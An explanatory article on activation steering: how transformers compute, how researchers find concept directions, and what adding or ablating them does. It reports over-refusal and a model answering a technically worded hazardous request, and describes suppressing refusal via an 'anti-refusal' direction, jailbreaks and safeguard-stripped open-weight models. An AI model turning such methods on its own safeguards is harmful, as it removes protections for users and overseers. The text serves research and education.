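# Steering language models with internal directions, and what happens when refusal is suppressed

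## How a language model computes an answer and learns to refuse

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting one small piece of it at a time. To make each prediction, the model computes many intermediate numbers, and researchers can find patterns in those numbers that go with a concept, a persona or a habit, such as declining harmful requests. Steering means strengthening or weakening such a pattern while the model runs, without retraining it. In February 2026, a team from MIT and the University of California San Diego published a steering method in the journal *Science*. The team searched for 512 concepts in several models, from a fear of buttons to a fondness for Boston, and strengthened or weakened them in the models' answers. According to the MIT News article *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models*, the researchers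 also strengthened a concept they called "anti-refusal", and a model then answered requests that it would normally decline.

### From a prompt to the next word

Given the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", the model first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then uses a table to convert each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. At this point, the vector for "blue" is the same whether the word describes the sky or a mood.

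Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017 that consists of a stack of similar layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention brings in context by giving each position a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions, so the vector at "blue" can reflect that "sky" came before it. The feed-forward network then processes each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this network as a kind of lookup. It contains many pattern detectors, and each adds its own fixed vector to the output, scaled by how strongly its pattern is present.

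For steering, the important detail is that a layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It adds to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output

This running total is called the residual stream, and the list of numbers it holds for one token at one layer is called an activation. An activation has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. The stream itself does no processing, so whatever a layer adds stays there until a later layer cancels it. A vector that an experimenter adds therefore reaches the later layers just as the model's own contributions do.

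After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's activation by one more table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. The tables and the settings of all the layers are the model's weights (or parameters). Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every prompt, while the activations change with each prompt.

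In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) measured how early the answer takes shape in eight models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer they trained a "lens", a simple map that estimates the model's eventual prediction from the intermediate activation. Across roughly the first fifth of the layers, the share of positions where the lens's top candidate matched the eventual prediction rose from 20% to 35%. The middle layers, about 59% of the depth, mostly narrowed down the candidates. Only the last fifth put the chosen token into the form that the unembedding matrix needs, and when the researchers applied that matrix directly to early activations, they found almost nothing. An activation halfway through the model can therefore hold a lot of information that has not reached the output yet, but extracting it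 requires knowing where in that long list of numbers to look.

### Directions, projections and the linear representation hypothesis

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper. For example, (2, 1) goes two steps right and one step up. An activation is also a vector, but it can have thousands of entries, which is too many to draw. A direction is a vector that we use only for where it points, and by convention we give it length one.

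The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For the direction r = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation (2, 1), it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Because r has length one, this number is the activation's component along r, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction. The projection is the part of the activation that lies along r, here 2 × r, or (1.2, 1.6). Much of the steering literature uses two operations. The first subtracts the projection from the activation, which leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is zero. The second adds a multiple of r to the original activation. Adding 3 × r, for example, gives (3.8, 3.4), whose component along r is 5.

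If r stood for politeness, the component would measure how much politeness the activation contains. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* compares this to a slider. As the model processes an input, it sets thousands of sliders at once, each along its own direction. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that real concepts behave like this. In its simplest form, described in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), every concept has a vector, and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. These vectors need not be at right angles to each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of overlapping vectors for "cat" and "happy", where reading off "cat" cleanly means taking the dot product with a separate vector chosen at right angles to "happy". A concept also need not sit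 in any single entry of the list. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with the matrices that connect to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

The idea goes back to word vectors. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) reported that subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a vector closest to that of "Queen". This example somewhat overstates how well the method works. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, a later set of word vectors, scored 75% on analogy tests of this kind but below 30% on a larger one.

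In their survey, Lee and colleagues criticize how loosely researchers use the hypothesis, which became a catchphrase after 2022. The strong version, that every concept a network uses is a direction, has clear counterexamples, such as models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some concepts are directions, is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a concept that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues want each claim to name the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. One of their cases shows why the exact concept matters. Researchers had trained a small model on moves from the board game Othello, then used simple classifiers called probes to try to read the board from its activations. Probes for "black" versus "white", which the researchers tried first, were right 62–75% of the time. Probes for "mine" versus "yours"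 were right 99% of the time, which showed that the model did represent the board, but in those terms.

A probe can show that a concept is readable from the activations, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes.

Image researchers had been shifting a generator's internal values along chosen directions since at least 2016, for example to make faces smile. The approach had precursors in text too, but it took hold for language models in 2023. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested a model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that play on common misconceptions. A probe on the model's activations told true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more accurately than the model itself answered. So the researchers shifted activations along directions associated with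 true answers, and the share of truthful answers from a model called Alpaca rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. But a model can be perfectly truthful by saying "I have no comment", so they had to tune the strength of the shift to keep the answers useful.

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, made a steering vector from only two prompts. They subtracted the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the difference while the model was processing "I hate you because", which made the continuation adoring. At the best setting, a similar vector for weddings made the model mention weddings more than 90% of the time, against about 2% without it. Later that year, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, named the wider approach and extended it to honesty, power-seeking and harmlessness, the last of which bears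 on refusal.

### Where refusal comes from

In pretraining, the long first phase of training, a model learns to continue all kinds of text, but little in that phase teaches it to refuse requests. Developers add refusal afterwards. In supervised fine-tuning, they pair example prompts with the answers they want and adjust the weights to make each token of those answers more probable. If some of the prompts are harmful and their paired answers are polite refusals, the model also learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that making about 5% of the training set such examples is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

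Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that a model trained this way learns to react to cues in the wording of the harmful examples, rather than only to the harm itself, and that some of those cues are harmless. The model then refuses harmless questions with the same phrasing, which is called over-refusal. Models also make the opposite error of answering harmful requests. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 model two prompts that asked for the same hazardous information. It refused the one that sounded malicious but answered the one that sounded technical.

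One training method grades the model's answer instead of trying to guess the user's intent. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1, so a truly unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little. OpenAI used this method in GPT-5 in 2025. A model trained this way can still refuse, but it can also give a partial, high-level answer where an older model had to either comply or refuse.

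Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three training methods on three open models and found that the method as well as the data changed how the model computes a refusal. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce general ability and responds to small, targeted corrections, but no method achieved all three. Lee and colleagues list refusal among the concepts with evidence of a linear representation in some models. A refusal direction is one that makes a model refuse when added and comply when removed.

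Developers' second tool is the system prompt, which takes less work than training. An application's operator places this text before the conversation, usually hidden from the user, to set a role, a tone or a list of things to decline. Training can teach a model to give these instructions priority, but the transformer still processes them as tokens, and they influence the answer by the same route as the user's words.

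A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, for instance by presenting the request as part of a story. Developers have made jailbreaking harder but haven't eliminated it. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half the time with ten attempts.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering, and who can do each

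Prompting, which includes jailbreaks, changes only the input text. Fine-tuning changes the weights for every later conversation. Steering changes the activations and leaves the text and weights alone, so an operator can switch it on for one answer and off for the next. Steering and fine-tuning overlap a little, because someone with the weights can build a similar change into them permanently. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. They were fairly enthusiastic because steering needs few examples and adds almost nothing to the cost of running a model, but they list reliability, long texts and the control of several concepts at once as unsolved problems.

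Turner and colleagues conjectured that steering could bring out behavior in a model that no prompt can. For example, a model that has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians will rate eloquent mathematics as improbable whatever the prompt, because it never saw any. Adding the activation patterns for eloquence and for mathematics together might still produce it. This possibility matters to safety researchers because tests that use only prompts may miss behavior that a change to the activations would bring out.

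The ways a person can change a model's behavior depend on their access to it. Someone who uses a model through a website or a programming interface can prompt it. Some companies also sell fine-tuning, which they run on their own machines and under their own rules. Steering requires reading and altering activations while the model is computing. Ordinary interfaces do not allow this, so in practice a person needs either the model's weights or a provider willing to offer steering.

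Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then prompt, fine-tune and steer it without asking permission. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the consequences. Users can switch off any filter that sits outside the model, and thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards are already in circulation. Developers also can't recall a flawed model once people have downloaded it. When an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version. It would not have that option with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The paper cites estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by only 6 to 12 months.

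Companies that keep their weights private can still steer their own models. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to bring up the bridge in its answers. Nobody outside the company could repeat the experiment on that model, so independent researchers who want to suppress refusal by changing a model's internals have to use models with publicly available weights.

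## How researchers find the direction for a concept

Researchers can record every activation in an open model that they run on their own machine. To find the direction for a concept, they usually write some prompts that bring the concept out and others that don't, run them all through the model, and compute a vector that separates the two sets of activations. They compute a separate vector for each layer they want to steer.

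The prompts can be simple. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) looked for the direction for fear of marriage by asking a model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it". In half of the prompts, they first told the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. Because the statements cover many subjects, this instruction is the main consistent difference between the two halves.

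### Difference-in-means

The simplest way to separate the two sets is to average each one and subtract. Suppose that activations had only three entries and we wanted a direction for formal tone. We record the activations for some formal texts and some informal ones, and get these averages:

formal mean = (4, 1, 1)

informal mean = (1, 2, 1)

difference = (3, −1, 0)

The difference has a length of √(9 + 1 + 0), or about 3.162. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction of length one, about (0.949, −0.316, 0). The average formal activation has a component of about 3.48 along this direction, and the average informal activation has a component of about 0.32.

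The third entry of the direction is zero because both sets have the same average there. That entry might represent the text being in English, for example, which is true of both sets. But the subtraction keeps everything that differs between the two averages, including differences unrelated to tone. If all the formal texts were business letters and all the informal ones were messages between friends, the direction would include business and friendship as well as formality.

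The choice of examples can therefore matter more than the arithmetic. In 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was given the task of improving the mathematics of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small open model that often got stuck repeating itself. Astra wrote short pairs of texts with and without repetition, used them to build a direction for looping, and edited the weights so that activations shifted along it. In *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) showed that this edit is a form of activation steering. They also found that Astra's short artificial texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's real answers did, presumably because real answers that loop differ from the others in many ways besides the looping.

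### Principal components and probes

Principal component analysis (PCA) also starts from differences, but doesn't average them. Researchers pair each activation that contains the concept with one that doesn't, subtract one from the other, and use PCA to find the line along which these differences extend furthest. If every pair differed by (3, −1, 0), PCA would give the same direction as difference-in-means. But if the third entry also differed by +10 in half of the pairs and by −10 in the other half, for some unrelated reason, PCA would return the third entry as the main direction. These differences would cancel in an average, but they add up in PCA because it squares them. PCA also doesn't determine which end of the line points toward the concept, so researchers use the labels to decide.

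Researchers train a linear probe to predict whether an activation comes from a prompt with the concept (labeled 1) or without it (labeled 0). The probe takes the dot product of the activation with a list of weights, and training adjusts the weights to fit the predictions to the labels. Linear regression fits the dot product to the labels directly, while logistic regression first converts it into a probability. With either method, researchers scale the trained weights to length one and use them as the concept vector.

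A direction that is good for detecting a concept may not be as good for producing it. For example, if the first entry of an activation is the sum of formality and text length, and the third is length alone, a probe can read formality perfectly by subtracting the third from the first. Its weights then point along (1, 0, −1). But adding that vector to an activation also lowers the third entry, as if the text had become shorter, whereas a change in formality alone would leave that entry unchanged. Difference-in-means avoids this side effect if the formal and informal texts have similar lengths, because it then gives (1, 0, 0).

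In practice the two methods often perform similarly. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, compared them on six behaviors in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. For each behavior, they counted how many more of 50 answers went in the desired direction with steering than without it. Difference-in-means did clearly better on willingness to coordinate with other AIs (38% against 24%), and the probe did better on preferring short-term rewards (8% against 2%). On the other four behaviors, the methods differed by at most four percentage points, or two answers out of 50. Both methods had limited effects, and for most of the behaviors neither changed more than a fifth of the answers.

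### Recursive Feature Machines

With a linear probe, raising an entry of the activation by one always changes the score by the same amount, regardless of the other entries. A Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) uses a more flexible predictor and finds the direction in which that predictor's output changes most.

The predictor is kernel regression, which compares a new activation with all the training examples and gives nearby examples more influence than distant ones. The similarity between two activations x and z is

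K(x, z) = exp(−distance(x, z) / L)

so identical activations have a similarity of 1 and distant ones are close to 0. The constant L sets how quickly the similarity falls. The prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities to all the examples, and fitting means choosing the weights so that the predictions come close to the known labels. In the first round, the distance is the ordinary straight-line one, which treats every direction in activation space alike.

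Next, the algorithm computes a gradient at each training example, a vector that lists how fast the prediction would change if each entry of the activation increased slightly. A gradient of (3, −1, 0) means that the prediction rises quickly with the first entry, falls more slowly with the second and doesn't change with the third. The algorithm multiplies each entry of the gradient by every entry, including itself, which gives a square table called the outer product. For this gradient, its rows are (9, −3, 0), (−3, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). The average of these tables over all the examples is the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. The algorithm averages the tables instead of the gradients because a flexible predictor's output can rise along a direction in one region and fall along it in another. Opposite gradients would cancel in an average, but they have the same outer product, so both add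 to the AGOP.

The algorithm then uses this table, M, to measure distance in a new way:

distance(x, z) = √((x − z)ᵀ M (x − z))

With the table above, two activations that differ by 1 in the first entry are 3 apart, while two that differ only in the third entry are 0 apart, however large the difference. The algorithm fits the kernel regression again with the new distances, computes a new table, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. As a result, differences that help to predict the concept count for more in the distance, and other differences count for less.

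The concept vector is the top eigenvector of the final table, the direction along which the predictions change most, on average, across the examples. For the table above, it is again (0.949, −0.316, 0). As with PCA, the labels determine its sign. If the predictor were a linear probe, the gradient would be the same at every example, and the top eigenvector would be the probe's weights. RFM can improve on a probe only when the relation between activations and the concept isn't linear.

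### The 512-concept study

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin used RFMs to find the 512 concepts in their *Science* study. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026), finding a concept and steering toward it took fewer than 500 training examples and less than a minute on a single A100, a data-center graphics chip. For "conspiracy theorist", they used 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones, according to MIT News.

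The 512 concepts fall into five classes of roughly 100 each:

- fears, such as of insects or marriage
- experts, such as a medievalist
- moods, such as boastful or detachedly amused
- places that someone might love, such as Kuala Lumpur
- personas, such as Ada Lovelace or Neil deGrasse Tyson

The researchers worked with open models, including Llama and DeepSeek, and the method also worked in Chinese and Hindi. They found newer and larger models easier to steer, so a failure on an old, small model is weak evidence that the method would fail on current ones.

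Radhakrishnan then returned to the same benchmark with Davarmanesh and Wilson, and they found that the *Science* team's way of extracting vectors succeeded only 49.3% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. For each concept, they asked the steered model five questions, such as what the scariest thing in the world is, and tried several steering coefficients, which set how strongly the vector is added. GPT-4o judged the answers. A question counted as a success if at least one coefficient produced a fitting answer, so the success rate would be lower for someone who had to pick one coefficient in advance.

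Much of the problem came from the choice of token. Each activation belongs to one token, so researchers have to choose which token's activations to compare. In Llama's chat format, every prompt ends with the same four formatting tokens, which mark where the model's answer begins. Because these tokens come after the whole prompt, attention can bring information from all of it into their activations. The *Science* team had always used the third of these tokens. With that token, Davarmanesh and colleagues could steer toward only about 10% of fears. With the first token and everything else unchanged, they could steer toward about 75%. For moods, the third token worked better, at 99% against 73% for the first.

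No single token was best for every class, and the best choice may also differ from layer to layer. With four tokens and 32 layers, there are 4³² combinations, or about 18 billion billion, far too many to test. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead measured how much attention each token gives to the instruction that introduces the concept. In each layer, they picked the token that gave it the most, assuming its activation would contain the most information about the concept. This change alone raised the overall success rate from 49.3% to 78.2%. In one example, they steered the model toward a fear of bacteria and asked it for the scariest thing in the world. It described a never-ending nightmare when they used the third token, but tapeworms in contaminated water when they used the attention-guided choice. Tapeworms aren't bacteria, but they are much closer to the intended concept.

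Their second change was to the labels. Ordinary training gives every prompt with the instruction a label of 1, but an instruction to be afraid of snakes matters much more for "What is your greatest fear?" than for "What color is the sky?" Davarmanesh and colleagues replaced the 1 with the amount of attention that the chosen token gave to the instruction. With these "soft" labels, RFM reached 94.8%. They tried more coefficients with soft labels than with ordinary ones, which gave soft labels more chances to succeed, but using the same wider range with ordinary labels hardly changed the result.

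The researchers also ran the simpler methods on the same 512 concepts:

| Method | Third token throughout | Attention-guided token | Attention-guided token and soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Difference-in-means | 42.1% | 74.4% | not applicable |
| PCA | 40.9% | 73.8% | not applicable |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% | not reported |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

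Choosing a better token improved difference-in-means by 32 points, while switching to RFM added only 7 points with the old token and 4 with the new one. RFM's clearer advantage is that it can use soft labels, which difference-in-means and PCA can't do in their usual form.

The gains were less consistent in larger models. Soft labels raised the success rate from 74.7% to 83.0% in Llama-3.3-70B but lowered it from 83.0% to 72.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. In the latter model, they slightly outperformed ordinary labels only with three times as much training data.

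The third part of the method uses a statistical test to find the layers where the chosen token's attention to the instruction is unusually high. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the middle layers scored highest, but steering every layer except the first worked best. In Llama-3.3-70B, steering the highest-scoring half of the layers worked about as well as steering nearly all of them.

These results make it hard to trust claims that a concept cannot be steered. Someone who had tested the fears with only the third token would have missed usable directions for nine out of ten of them, and might have concluded that those directions did not exist. A failed attempt rules out only one combination of prompts, token, labels, method and coefficients. A negative claim is more convincing if the researchers have varied all of these and shown that the same procedure works for similar concepts.

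Even when a vector steers a model successfully, it may not represent one specific concept. Researchers can also train a steering vector directly, by adjusting its entries until the model produces the desired output. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a model toward four different tasks, depending on which of four strengths it has. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward their own task but, when added together, steer toward an unrelated third one. If each vector represented one concept, increasing its strength should produce more of the same behavior, and adding two vectors should produce a mixture of their behaviors.

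These vectors are arguably artificial, while difference-in-means starts from activations that occur in ordinary use. Hewitt replies that an average in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and that trained vectors steer better. The experiments show that a vector can reliably produce a behavior without being the model's own representation of it, although they don't show that a difference-in-means vector for formal tone would produce something else at double strength.

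### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

All of these methods start from a chosen concept. An alternative is to collect everything the model represents and search through it afterwards. In an interview with MIT News, Radhakrishnan compared this to fishing for a single species with a big net, and the *Science* team's approach to using bait.

Neurons are the pattern detectors in a model's feed-forward networks, and each neuron's activation is a single number. A single neuron may not isolate a concept, even though it is the obvious place to look, because many neurons seem to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of a neuron in an image model, Inception v1, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A researcher who amplified such a neuron to get more cats might get cars as well.

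The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. On a sheet of paper, only two directions can be at right angles, and any third overlaps with at least one of them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, though, an enormous number can be nearly at right angles to one another. A model can therefore give each concept its own direction, with little interference as long as only a few concepts are present at once. But each concept is then spread over many neurons, which also help represent other concepts.

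A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, called features, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

features = ReLU(encoder × activation + a constant vector)

rebuilt activation = decoder × features + another constant vector

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while keeping most features at zero, for example by penalizing the sum of their values. The SAE that Zhao and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, while the model's activations have 4,096 entries. Each feature's column in the decoder is a vector in activation space and can serve as a steering vector. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so people or other language models read the texts in which a feature is most active and name it.

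Anthropic researchers used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held the feature at a high value, the model generated text claiming to be the bridge.

SAEs have several weaknesses, though. Each model needs its own SAE, and Zhao and colleagues point out that training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, which are poor measures of which features matter to the model. Good scores also don't guarantee meaningful features. When other researchers trained SAEs on networks with random weights, the usual summary scores often could not show whether the features came from anything a model had learned.

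An SAE can also help with a concept chosen in advance. Zhao and colleagues passed their examples through one, kept only the features that differed most between the two sets, rebuilt the activations from those features, and then computed difference-in-means as usual. With the best of four settings, the success rate rose from 38% to 46% for coordination with other AIs and from 16% to 26% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but fell from 34% to 32% for refusal. Some of these gains could be chance, because each behavior had only 50 prompts and the figures come from the best setting.

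### The case for single neurons

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already reported in January, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. Cammarata made a much broader claim in October, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Each neuron has two "poles", one for positive activation and one for negative. Cammarata estimated that in the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

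Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the older view and now thinks that researchers misread the evidence for it. Many neurons that look polysemantic have grown from detecting one pattern to detecting neighboring ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the first and last stages would think the two patterns were unrelated. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now also thinks that the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts have in common.

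Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90% a rough number, which depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton's estimate doesn't contradict Cammarata's, because researchers can know what most of a model's parts respond to and still understand little about how they work together.

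In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published better measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages that strongly activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, and the researchers accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

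In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to the residual stream, whereas most earlier work had looked at what makes them fire. For example, one neuron in a Llama model makes the word "John" more likely both when it fires for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when it fires for one about the author of the fourth Gospel (John). Those inputs seem unrelated if we look only at what makes the neuron fire. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this doesn't show that each neuron has only one meaning.

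The results may also depend on the model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test by Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%, compared with about 8% in the model Tigges and colleagues tested. The share fell with size, but the number of neurons needed per token rose about twentyfold because larger models have so many more. Even if each neuron has a clear role, an explanation of a single prediction gets longer as models grow.

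Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, concept vectors in the stream will overlap somewhat even if the neurons are clean, and adding one will slightly activate others.

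Neurons could be a convenient source of steering vectors. Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, so every model comes with a large collection of ready-made directions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons with either a simple similarity search or a Claude agent that used descriptions of when each neuron fires and what it contributes. These neurons' vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did, and finding them took no labeled examples.

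## What happens when a direction is added or removed

To steer a model with a concept vector, researchers either add a multiple of the vector to an activation or remove the activation's component along it. For an activation h and a concept vector v of length one, the two operations are:

addition: h + αv

directional ablation: h − (h · v)v

A positive steering coefficient α strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. Directional ablation has no coefficient, because the activation determines how much to subtract.

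### Subtracting a constant and removing a component

The direction for formal tone in the previous section was v = (0.949, −0.316, 0). Suppose a token's activation is h = (2, 0, 1), so its component along v is about 1.90. Adding two units of v gives about (3.90, −0.63, 1) and raises the component to about 3.90. Ablation subtracts 1.90 × v, which leaves about (0.2, 0.6, 1), whose component along v is zero. Neither operation changes the third entry, because v is zero there.

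Adding the direction with a coefficient of −1.90 would have the same effect on this activation as ablation, but not on others. The average formal activation had a component of 3.48, and the average informal one had a component of 0.32. Subtracting 1.90 from both leaves 1.58 and −1.58. The gap between them doesn't change, so later layers can still distinguish formal from informal text. Ablation sets both components to zero, so the direction no longer carries information about tone.

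A large negative coefficient can also push the text toward the opposite of the concept, such as slang, whereas ablation only sets the component along the direction to zero. But zero isn't necessarily neutral. If activations normally have a component of about 5, with or without the concept, ablation gives all of them an unusual value. Later layers can also add the component back, so ablating it in a single layer may not have a lasting effect.

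### Choosing the layer and the tokens

Researchers who steer a single layer often pick one in the middle, because very early activations contain little context and the last layers mostly put an already chosen token into its final form. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as hardiness and helplessness. They steered three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters each, one layer at a time within the middle third, and found that steering worked across a broad range of these layers.

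Larger models don't all follow this pattern. The most promising layers, by the attention measure of Davarmanesh and colleagues, were mostly toward the front in Llama-3.3-70B but toward the back in two Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Researchers who steer many layers at once have to use smaller coefficients, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream.

Steering can add the vector to the activations of every token, only the answer's tokens, or only the last token. Steering the prompt's tokens also affects the answer, because attention carries information from them to later tokens.

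### Why strong steering produces incoherent text

A coefficient that is too small has no visible effect, and one that is too large ruins the text. To see what happens in between, suppose that a model is choosing among three words, with scores of 4 for "table", 2 for "glad" and 0 for "ecstatic". Each unit of a vector for joy raises the score of "glad" by 1 and that of "ecstatic" by 2, and leaves "table" unchanged. Softmax then gives these probabilities:

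| Steering coefficient | "table" | "glad" | "ecstatic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 4 | 2% | 12% | 87% |

As steering strength increases, "glad" becomes more likely and then less likely. Its score keeps rising, but the score of "ecstatic" rises faster. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves that most words follow this pattern in a simplified model, and that words unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. At moderate strengths, the concept is therefore prominent but the model still has many words to choose from. The simplified model unrealistically treats each concept as a separate set of words, but the researchers found the same rise and fall in real language models.

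They tested eleven models in all, and also measured how steering affects the prediction of ordinary text. For small coefficients, the increase in prediction error is roughly proportional to α², so doubling the coefficient roughly quadruples the increase. A fully trained model is already close to the lowest error it can reach on such text, so a small step in either direction raises the error slowly at first, then faster. On a million tokens of web text, every model showed this U-shaped curve around zero. The result concerns average prediction, so it doesn't rule out gains on a particular task, such as the truthfulness questions that Li and colleagues used.

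With very large coefficients, the model's output stops depending on the prompt. Before each layer processes an activation, the model rescales it to a standard size. If αv is much larger than h, the rescaled result is almost the same as for v alone. A question about the sky and a request for a recipe then lead to nearly identical probabilities for the next word. In the most extreme tests, the most likely words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" when steering toward joy, and "algebra" and "Pythagorean" when steering toward mathematics. The model can't form a sentence if it keeps choosing from such a short list. In some cases, the most likely token was a dash or a period.

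Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the largest coefficient that doesn't cause this collapse. Below that limit, a user can look for the coefficient that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the prediction error acceptable. The best coefficient varies from prompt to prompt, so a fixed one will be too weak for some and too strong for others.

### Angle and length

A coefficient is also hard to interpret because adding a direction changes both the angle and the length of an activation. In the formality example, h has a length of 2.24 and makes an angle of 32° with v. Adding two units increases the length to 4.07 and reduces the angle to 17°. If the activation were ten times longer, (20, 0, 10), adding the same two units would reduce the angle only to 29°. The same coefficient can therefore have a drastic effect in one model or layer and a negligible effect in another.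 Scherbakov and colleagues allowed for this by setting their coefficients as fractions of the typical activation length in each layer.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) studied changes in angle and length separately in seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Probes worked about as well on activations scaled to the same length, while probes given only the length did little better than guessing. For these concepts, at least, nearly all the information is in the angle.

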